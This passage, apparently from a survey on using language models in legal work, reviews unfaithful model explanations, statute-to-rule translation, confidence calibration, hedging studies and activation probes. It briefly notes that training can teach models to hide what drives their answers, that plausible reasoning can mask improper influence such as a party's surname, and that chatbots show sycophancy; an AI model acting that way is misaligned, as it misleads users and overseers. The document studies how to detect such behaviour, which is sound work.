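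Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this argument, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, yet it helps a doctor check the diagnosis. They still want a stricter standard for models than for people, because people's accounts can be tested against documents and other evidence, training can teach models to hide what drives their answers, and researchers can inspect a model's internal state. These are good reasons for developers to make explanations more faithful, but a lawyer who can verify every step of a memo can use it in the meantime.

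The reply works best when the law determines the answer. For example, whether a lawsuit is late depends on a few dates and a rule. If those are correct, it doesn't matter that the debtor's name also influenced the model, because the name can't change the correct answer.

Checking a model's written reasoning works much less well where the law leaves a choice. Suppose a statute lets the court award a tenant anything up to twice the deposit. A model might recommend the maximum for one tenant because the landlord ignored three letters, and half as much for another because the landlord eventually apologised. Both reasons are acceptable and both awards are lawful, so a reader couldn't tell from either explanation if the tenants' surnames had actually made the difference. People affected by such decisions may have a legal right to an explanation, and an acceptable justification could hide the real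 basis for the decision from them.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, found a small example of this kind of influence. They gave SaulLM-7B, a model trained on legal texts, a case in which two men with a knife robbed someone on a dark road. The model's judgment was "Robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but not when the victim was a programmer or a volunteer. For the volunteer, the judgment was "Not mentioned".

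The researchers measured which words mattered using a method similar to ContextCite's, but they masked every possible combination of phrases and also scored groups of phrases. Legal experts and volunteers had marked which phrases were relevant. In both the judge and the volunteer versions, more than 80% of the measured influence was proper, so a fairly small improper influence was enough to change the result. A written explanation for the judge's case could have cited the knife and the stolen belongings and been legally correct.

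This is one case and one small model. Across several sets of cases, Chen and colleagues report that more than half of the influence on the four models they tested was improper, but their labels were strict. In an assault case, they treated the fact that the men "had an argument" beforehand as irrelevant, and some lawyers would disagree. The robbery example also produced an error that a reader could spot, since robbing a volunteer is still robbery, but a discretionary award would contain no such obvious error. A reader can check for improper influence by changing the one fact that should not matter, running the case again several times, and comparing the results, which is the same idea as a hint test.

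### Turning a provision into rules

In another approach, a person or a language model translates a legal provision into formal rules, and an ordinary program applies them, so users don't have to rely on the model's explanation of its own reasoning. The idea is much older than language models. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act written as a computer program.

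California's four-year limit on debt claims takes two lines:

deadline = date of last payment + 4 years

timely = the filing date is on or before the deadline

For a lawsuit filed on 1 March 2024, the program would give these results:

| Last payment | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2020 | 14 June 2024 | Timely |
| 14 June 2019 | 14 June 2023 | Late |

The program can print each step it carried out to compute the result, so the printout is a faithful explanation. Anyone can change the payment date and see whether the result changes. The same input always gives the same answer.

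But the explanation covers only what the program did. If the program receives a misread payment date, it will apply the rule correctly to the wrong date, so a reviewer still has to look at the page.

The translation can also be wrong. Suppose the law pauses the time limit while the debtor lives abroad, and this debtor spent ten months abroad after the last payment in June 2019. The deadline moves to 14 April 2024, so the lawsuit is timely. The two-line program has no rule for time abroad, so it reports that the lawsuit is late. Its explanation is still faithful to how it reached that answer, and a reader who doesn't know about the exception would find it convincing.

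Vague terms cause a different problem. Many limitation periods start when the plaintiff discovered the harm, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. A program can add four years to that date, but it can't work out what reasonable care required, so the date has to come from somewhere else. If it comes from a language model, users again can't inspect how the hardest part of the decision was made, and the calculation that follows may make the result look more certain than it is.

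### Ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, tested how far language models agree when they translate law into formal logic. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to translate ten provisions of EU law. Each translation is a tree of yes-or-no conditions joined by operators such as AND and OR, with the legal consequence at the top.

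Comparing the trees is hard because the models use different words and divide the conditions differently. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 match conditions that meant the same thing. A program called a SAT solver then searched for combinations of answers that would lead two trees to different results. Claude turned some of these combinations into short stories that a lawyer could read.

The nine translations of each provision give 36 pairs, or 360 across all provisions. In 304 pairs, the trees had enough in common to compare usefully, and about half of those disagreed on at least one combination. Trees with more matching conditions were no more likely to agree on the outcome, so a reviewer can't infer from similar structure that two translations are equivalent.

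One disagreement concerned a contract with a gym. EU law on unfair terms applies to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually, and the translations defined this differently:

Kimi K2.5: not negotiated = drafted in advance AND the supplier can't prove negotiation

Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1: not negotiated = drafted in advance OR the supplier can't prove negotiation

In the story, the gym's manager made up a clause during the sign-up meeting and later couldn't prove that the customer had negotiated it. The clause was not drafted in advance, so under Kimi's version it counts as negotiated and the customer loses the protection. The versions with OR protect the customer, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct. A lawyer can point to the wrong operator in the formal version and replace it, while such a mistake would be easy to miss in a page of prose.

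Another disagreement had no simple fix. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Eight models disagreed on whether the ban covers a system sold to police forces. Four treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right, while the other four also required the data to have been lawfully acquired. The European Commission, in its guidelines, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also disagree about how to read the wording. A formal rule has to adopt one reading, and a user who sees only the program's result would not know that anyone had chosen it.

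The study may overstate how often translations would disagree in practice. Two trees count as different even if they disagree only on a very unusual case, and the researchers deliberately chose complicated provisions. They also gave the models only the text of each provision, without the definitions and guidelines that a lawyer would consult. On the other hand, the method can't detect a mistake that all the translations share. Also, no expert systematically checked whether Claude had matched the conditions correctly.

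### The case for interpretable models

According to Barez and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand directly, instead of using a black box and explaining it afterwards. If an added explanation matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation alone to make the decisions. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user usually can't tell which.

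The limitation program meets Rudin's standard, as would a short list of conditions for a benefit or a table that gives points for a few known facts. Language models are much harder to build this way. Researchers have trained experimental ones with far fewer internal connections, which makes their computations easier to follow, but Barez and colleagues note that such models would have to be impractically large to perform as well as ordinary ones.

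Rudin's advice therefore suits the parts of legal work that have clear inputs and a definite result, such as deadlines, interest and eligibility. Nobody has an interpretable model that can read a 55-page court file or draft a brief, but the two kinds of system can share a task. A tool like the Default Assistant can find the last payment, a reviewer can confirm the date, and a program can apply the four-year limit. The reviewer doesn't need to know why the model picked that date, because they can check it against the page.

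## Confidence scores and uncertainty warnings

Checking one date against a source page is easy, but a lawyer with a memo of 60 statements may have time to check only ten of them. A confidence signal should show which ten most need checking.

### Three sources of a confidence signal

One source of confidence scores is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. This works best for very short answers, such as "yes" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. In longer answers, the probability also depends on the wording, because it is divided between sentences that mean the same thing, such as "the landlord must repay everything" and "the tenant gets it all back".

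Software can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, on a scale from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, but the model predicts the number in the same way as the rest of its text. A third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree, which multiplies the cost. (Probes for invented names are a separate kind of tool.)

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared word probabilities with stated confidence in a puzzle game. A person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 had to pick it out from a set of similar ones. It picked the right piece 53% of the time. Its word probabilities for these picks averaged 97%, while the confidence it stated when asked separately averaged 55%. Word probabilities weren't available for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

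### Calibration error

A confidence signal is well calibrated if answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups, and compare each group's average confidence (c) with its accuracy (a). With n answers in a group and N in total:

calibration error = (n₁/N)|a₁ − c₁| + (n₂/N)|a₂ − c₂| + …

Here is an invented example with 100 answers in three groups:

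| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 0.15 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 0.05 |
| 55% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.09.

A low calibration error doesn't make a signal useful. In this example, 72 of the 100 answers are correct, so a tool that gave every answer a confidence of 72% would have a calibration error of zero, but a lawyer couldn't use it to decide what to check. Researchers therefore also measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

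In the puzzle game, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.15, compared with 0.44 for word probabilities, but both scored about 65% on the second measure. Poelitz and colleagues rescaled the word probabilities, which cut the calibration error to 0.16 but didn't make them any better at separating right picks from wrong ones.

Newer models still give high confidence scores to many of their own wrong answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had confidence scores above 80 out of 100, and only 15 had scores below 50. Someone who checked only the answers scored 80 or below would have missed those 120 errors.

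*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models did better than the human tester.

The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much larger on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only about 10%, for a calibration error of 0.513. Choosing problems with high estimates probably widened the gap, because the model is more likely to have overestimated its chances on those problems.

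### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The software asks the same question several times and groups answers that mean the same thing, usually with the help of another language model. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a model answers the question about the tenant's deposit ten times. Six answers say the landlord must repay all of it, three say the landlord must do so only if the landlord acted in bad faith, and one says the landlord owes nothing.

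| Group | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Repay all of it | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Only if in bad faith | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Owes nothing | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

If all ten answers say the landlord must repay everything, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is zero because ln 1 is 0. It is still zero if all ten answers are wrong, for example because the model learned a rule that the legislature has since changed. Semantic entropy can therefore detect guesses that vary between attempts, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

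Models can also give consistent but wrong answers about real contracts. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models make each of 30 judgments about contracts twelve times. Jev, the decision-making model, gave the same answer every time on 24 of them, and 3 of those answers were wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash was consistent on 25 and wrong on 4 of those.

### Asking a legal question twenty times

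Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested how stable models' answers are when the law is unclear. They had a model summarise the facts and the best arguments on each side of 500 federal appeals decisions in which one judge had dissented. They then asked three other models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, to zero.

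Claude 3.5 still named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable even if only one of the 20 answers differed. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in them; they differed in how much weight they gave each argument.

On questions like these, instability can be a useful warning that the law is open to argument. Stability is harder to interpret, because Claude 3.5 was the most stable model but agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time. Even if all its answers to unstable questions went against the court, Claude must have given 20 identical answers against the court on more than a third of the questions. Some of those answers may be legally sound, since a judge dissented in every case, but their agreement hides how close the question was.

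All three models date from 2024, and newer ones can be very stable on clearer questions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The question was whether Kansas law, which caps damages, or Nebraska law, which doesn't, applied to a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made the legally correct choice every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran point out that some judges may have been using discretion that the law allowed them. The study used a different kind of question as well as newer models, so it doesn't show how stable GPT-5 would be on the split decisions.

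Stable answers can also differ from human judgments. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) cites a study of the ordinary meaning of legal terms in which GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers despite rewording, but they matched human judgments poorly.

A model's settings can also affect how closely its repeated answers agree. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models repeatedly marked Thai bar exam essays at temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness. Claude 4.6 Opus gave almost exactly the same marks each time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied. A tool that measures agreement at this setting could therefore report near-perfect agreement for Claude even if its marks were wrong.

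*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that because model uncertainty is measurable, legal actors can choose when to use a model and when to be sceptical. This makes sense for contested questions, where repeated answers are likely to differ, but less so when a model has learned the wrong rule and repeats it consistently.

### When the right authority is missing

*Commit or Abstain?* tested whether models decline to answer when they should, using passages from US court opinions that cite another case. The researchers removed the note describing what the cited case decided, and the model had to pick the right description from five options or choose "none". For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, they replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct.

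Six ordinary text-generating models picked a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those passages. In one passage, a court cited *In re Bernal* to explain why it would not introduce a new remedy just because it looked fairer in hindsight. All six models picked the same wrong description, which came from an unrelated case.

The study also tested four decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious, picked a wrong description in 30% of the passages where no description was right. But it also chose "none" in 26% of the passages where the right description was available, compared with less than 8% for every generative model.

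The generative models were mostly cheap ones on low reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better. But every model had "none" as an explicit option. A lawyer who asks for a case supporting an argument doesn't usually offer that option, and without it the model may be even less likely to report that it found nothing.

In a pilot, GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence was a poor warning of its errors, averaging 91% on wrong answers. Rejecting answers below 90% confidence removed many of the errors, but a firm would need a set of questions with known answers to find the right cut-off.

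### Fewer answers or fewer errors

A tool that gives fewer answers will usually make fewer errors, but it leaves more work for the lawyer. *Commit or Abstain?* measured this by accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model, pplx-decider, picked the same option. The rest went to a person for review. The last three rows of the table show the total cost per 100 passages, assuming a wrong citation costs 1, 5 or 10 times as much as a needless review.

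| | Gemini alone | Only when both models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Needless reviews | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Cost if a wrong citation counts as 1 review | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Cost if it counts as 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| Cost if it counts as 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

Requiring agreement is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as harmful as a needless review. For a lawyer who could face sanctions, a wrong citation is far more harmful than that. The lawyer would also have to review the passages that really do lack a correct option, which the table's count of needless reviews excludes.

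When one wrong citation was treated as being as bad as ten human reviews, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the passages to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less, but the tool saved much less work. The exact figures depend on the test, in which 31% of passages had no correct option, and that share may be very different in real research.

### How models word their uncertainty

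Most users never see a probability. They see phrases such as "it is clear that" or "this may", and these can misrepresent the model's uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared how decisively a model words each statement with how often its repeated answers support that statement, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − average of |decisiveness − agreement|

Suppose a model writes "the landlord must clearly repay the whole deposit", which counts as fully decisive (1), but only 12 of 20 repeated answers support it (0.6). The difference is 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. If all 20 answers supported the statement, the score would be 1, even if they were all wrong.

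The 16 models tested, from 2024 and 2025, mostly did badly. Telling them to express uncertainty helped only a little, and methods that adjust a model's confidence to match its accuracy sometimes made the score worse.

Models also have trouble putting a known probability into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models simulated predictions and had them choose from a list of phrases such as "unlikely" and "very likely". Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. The models usually chose the same phrase for the same numbers, but the order of the phrases often didn't match the order of the numbers. They did worst at describing how uncertain a prediction was. A product that already has a well-calibrated number should probably show it next to any description.

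For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked GPT-4o to include a phrase expressing its confidence in every answer. Across five languages, about 15% of the answers with strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", were wrong. The rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

### Whether people rely on confident wording

Rathi and colleagues also tested how people respond to such phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three languages, French, German and Japanese, and participants did half of the task in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

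People relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time on average, including 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. To estimate how often someone would rely on a wrong answer, the researchers multiplied this rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimate was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different sets of questions.

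GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but participants also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese, so the extra hedging gave them less protection. Participants relied even more on replies with no expression of confidence, such as "The answer is…", than on strongly worded ones.

### Warnings that help people reject wrong answers

A warning can make people accept fewer wrong answers just by making them accept fewer answers overall. To tell whether the warning helps, an experiment must also measure how often people accept right answers.

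In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…". Later papers describe their findings differently. Poelitz and colleagues write that the hedges made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy, while Warren, Shklovski and colleagues cite the study in *Show me the evidence* (2026) to support the claim that expressing uncertainty reduces overreliance.

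Poelitz and colleagues measured both kinds of answer in their own experiment. They showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle game and asked whether they would accept the AI's move. The AI was right only about 36% of the time. Each person saw one of five versions:

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
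| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The description alone helped people reject wrong moves because they could compare it with the instruction. Hedges placed only on wrong moves helped much more, but placing them required the answer key, which no real product would have.

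The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty are closer to what a product could offer. Compared with the description alone, they lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points and of right moves by 18. Neither change was statistically significant, and there was no sign that these hedges helped people tell right moves from wrong ones. Acceptance of the right moves that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

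### Explaining the uncertainty

Warren and colleagues tested whether explaining why a system is uncertain helps. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false, a certainty score and two evidence documents they could open. One group also saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. Another saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw no explanation.

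Participants accepted wrong verdicts 32% of the time with the uncertainty explanation, 39% with the verdict explanation and 36% with neither. These differences were not statistically significant. The explanations may have added little because participants had easy access to the evidence.

The certainty score had a clearer effect. People used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when the score was high and 47% when it was low. The researchers paired high and low scores equally with right and wrong verdicts, so the scores couldn't help anyone spot an error. The scores still influenced people, which suggests that a badly calibrated score in a real product could easily mislead users.

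### Highlighting the parts to check

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested a more detailed kind of warning. U-Lens highlights doubtful words, sentences and passages in a long answer, ranks them by how much they need checking, and suggests what might be wrong and how to check it. Eighteen people used U-Lens on one AI-written text and, on another, a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. For each text, participants could make five checks before passing it on to an imaginary teammate.

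Participants finished in 22 minutes on average with U-Lens, compared with 29 minutes with the labels. They used an average of 0.13 out of five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged the text they checked correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Both displays used the same basic confidence score, so most of the benefit probably came from how U-Lens presented the information and from the explanations it added. Every participant saw some kind of warning, so the study can't show whether highlighting is better than no warnings. All the participants were between 18 and 26, and the texts were about people, historical events and science, not law.

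Highlighting can also draw attention away from unmarked text. Some participants said they read that text less carefully, and one said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". In the puzzle experiment, people accepted 62% of the wrong moves that were not flagged as uncertain by the model, compared with 56% when there were no hedges. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it fits the same pattern. A lawyer using such a display should therefore also check a few unmarked statements, especially those that the outcome of the case depends on.

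## Displays of the model's internal state

The highlights in U-Lens come from a confidence score, but a tool can also base them on the model's activations. A language model passes each token through dozens of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations, for that token. In the open model Llama 2 13B, each list has 5,120 numbers. Many properties of a text leave a consistent pattern across these numbers. A person can't see the patterns by reading the list, but a probe can learn to detect one of them.

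A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The h values are the activations for one token. Training on labelled examples sets the weights and b, while the language model itself stays the same. Suppose a probe for invented names reads only three activations, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 2 and b = −1. With invented numbers, it might score two names like this:

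| Name | Activations | Total | Probability that the name is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obergefell | 0.5, 1, −1 | −2 | 12% |
| Wilgarten | 2, −1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |

The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computation to score each word as it appears. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model used this information to choose its words.

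### A probe for invented names, dates and citations

Training such a probe takes thousands of answers in which every invented item is marked. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked five open models for long, detailed answers, including some about landmark court cases and some with references. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then picked out the names, dates, citations and similar items, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted items with either of the last two labels as invented.

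These labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged items as false. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

A name or date often covers several tokens, and only one of them may be wrong, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". The researchers therefore gave each item the highest score of any of its tokens. They also trained a stronger probe that uses a technique called LoRA to make small adjustments to the language model. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the five models. The ranking score is how often an invented item scored higher than a genuine one. The other columns show the share of invented items caught when the tool wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones.

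| Method | Ranking, general questions | Caught | Ranking, medical questions | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities (perplexity) | 71% | 30% | 64% | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 71% | 39% | 60% | 26% |
| Linear probe | 87% | 65% | 87% | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 90% | 72% | 91% | 71% |

Both probes clearly beat the uncertainty measures, but a lawyer using them would still have a lot to check. Suppose a memo contains 200 names, dates and citations, 10 of them invented. At these rates, the LoRA probe would catch about seven of the invented ones and wrongly flag 19 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for high-stakes use. They also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token's score passed a cut-off, but reducing errors meaningfully this way meant losing about half of the correct answers.

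Looking up a case citation in a database works much better than using a probe. A probe is more useful for details that no database lists. The researchers published a legal answer with the probe's scores shown as yellow highlights. The answer mentions a person called Jonathan M. Madero and a BlackBerry phone. The probe scored such names and also flagged the phrase "at his residence in San Diego", which is an invented detail even though San Diego is a real city.

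That was partly luck, because the researchers did not design the probe for false claims about real things, such as an answer that credits *Miranda* with the right to same-sex marriage but contains no invented name. The probe also doesn't target faulty reasoning, or statements that contradict a document the user has supplied. It would therefore be poor at catching misdescribed holdings and overruled cases. It may detect more than invented names, since the same probes separated right from wrong solutions to maths problems fairly well, but this would need testing on legal answers before anyone relied on it.

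Probes trained on one model also worked on text from the others, usually losing only 2 to 4 points on the ranking score. A firm could therefore run text from a closed commercial model through an open one and score it there. The probe would then read the open model's internal state, not that of the model that wrote the text. It probably detects whether the open model recognises the name, which helps in checking whether something exists but doesn't explain why the commercial model mentioned it. The probes also did worse on text from larger models, so a small open model may be unreliable for checking a frontier model's answers.

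### What a chatbot assumes about its user

Other probes read what a model has inferred about the person typing. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a panel beside a chat window that displays the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used the chat version of Llama 2 13B and, to train the probes, had language models role-play 13,900 conversations with users of specified characteristics. To get a reading, the software adds a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and applies the probe to the activations at the end of that sentence.

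The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on role-played conversations held out for testing. With real people, their accuracy for age, gender and education averaged 78% after six turns. Across all turns, they were right more often about men (70%) than about women (59%).

Users can also override a guess. The software then adds numbers to the activations that push them towards, say, "male", and the model answers again. If the answer changes, the assumption can influence it, which a probe's reading alone can't establish. In a test with 30 questions for each characteristic, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings 93% to 100% of the time. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. With the user set to low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. The artificial push may be stronger than anything in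 a normal conversation, so the test doesn't measure how much the assumption affected the original answer.

Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used TalkTuner to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They tried it as an ordinary chat window, with the panel added, and with both the panel and its controls. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he lowered his status, the model planned only eight days. TalkTuner had also wrongly classified him as female, which matched how the model was treating him, as it had been suggesting dresses.

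Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had guessed correctly about them. Their trust often fell when they found stereotypes, for example when a woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. The study did not test whether the panel helped anyone predict or judge the model's answers.

A similar panel could be useful in legal advice. One participant found that answers became much shorter when the model's assumption about the user's education or socioeconomic status changed, and a tenant without a lawyer would want to know if their answer had been shortened this way. People testing an answer for improper influence could also use the panel to decide which assumption to change.

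### Predicting how a chatbot will behave

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used a circular chart to display the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each trait, they had a small Llama model answer the same questions under opposite instructions. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the activations, and a chatbot's score for the trait depends on how far its activations extend in that direction.

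The researchers asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support, and then to chat with it for ten minutes. Everyone predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait, and then 42 of them saw the chart. The predictions were significantly off for 11 of the 15 traits analysed. People tended to overestimate the chatbot's honesty and underestimate its sycophancy.

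The chart had no measurable effect on how often people revised their instructions, what kind of chatbot they ended up with, or how confident they were about predicting its behaviour. Participants did not repeat their predictions after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether it made those predictions more accurate. They still rated the chart's helpfulness at 6 out of 7.

After the session, people who saw the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for those who did not see it. This is weak evidence that the chart raised trust, because the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, and the final trust rating was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons that was significant. Higher trust would also be unwelcome if the chart's readings were poor, and the score for hallucination, which a lawyer would care about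 most, matched the intended level of the trait much less closely than the other scores.

In 2026 the same three researchers tested prediction directly, with 246 people and Llama 3.1 8B. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, calculated a score for each of six traits:

score = (a · v) / (v · v)

Here a is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, and v is the trait's direction. The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. A score of 0.5 means a extends half as far in the trait's direction as v does. The researchers then rescaled the scores so people could compare traits.

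Everyone chatted once without a display. For a second chat, the researchers randomly gave people no chart, a chart that stayed fixed from the start, or a chart that updated after every message. The updating version also plotted how a trait had changed during the conversation and pointed out the largest shift. Before and after each ten-minute chat, participants rated the chatbot on all six traits. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and compared them with the model's scores:

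error = √(average of (rating − score)²)

Without a chart, errors in the first session were about 0.6 to 0.7, and talking to the chatbot did not reduce them. In the second session, people with either chart had errors about a third of a standard deviation smaller than people without one. Errors were smaller with the updating chart than with the fixed one by a similar amount on the main measure, which used the average score over the whole conversation.

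This time, people without a chart came to trust the system more and grew more confident in their predictions over the study, while people with one showed no such increase. Ideally a display would do this, improving people's judgment without making them trust the system more.

However, the result depends on what counts as an error. The researchers compared people's ratings with the same kind of scores that the charts displayed, so someone could do well by copying the chart. They reply that participants had to judge a whole conversation, not one moment, but the updating chart also plotted the conversation's history, which makes copying easier. One participant ignored the chart, read the replies, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest empathy rating. The chatbot's internal empathy score was negative on every turn, so the researchers counted this rating as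 a large error, although many people reading the same replies might have agreed with it.

The researchers checked the scores against the trait levels set in the chatbot's instructions, and the two matched closely. Having independent readers rate the replies would be a stronger test. For the assistant persona, simulated messages meant to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages meant to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. A lawyer using the chart to check whether a chatbot was just agreeing with a weak argument might therefore see almost no change.

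### Features, graphs and unspoken words

A probe finds only what its developer chose to look for. To find other patterns, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. They then study the texts that activate each feature to work out what it represents.

An attribution graph connects the features behind one answer. Each point is a feature, each line estimates how much one feature affected another, and the graph ends at the word the model wrote. Researchers can check a line by switching off the feature where it starts and running the model again. They used this method to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. In the debt lawsuit, a graph might show whether the word "late" depended on the payment date or on the debtor's name. The model's written reasoning doesn't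 reliably reveal this.

The amount of material is a serious obstacle. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words. They tried averaging the activations over a whole message first. In one test, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The usual features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, but the strongest averaged feature related to wrong answers in number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. A language model picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time from the averaged features, compared with 95% from the usual ones.

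Features also leave out part of what the model does. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated how much performance drops when a model's real activations at one layer are replaced with ones rebuilt from features. Performance usually fell to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The tools have changed since then, but the estimate shows why a graph of features may not fully explain an answer.

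A newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, converts activations into a list of words for concepts the model may be about to express, even if they never appear in its answer. For example, "France" might appear on the list while the model works out which currency a traveller needs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses a formula built by estimating how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the words the model is likely to produce, then averaging these effects over many positions in text.

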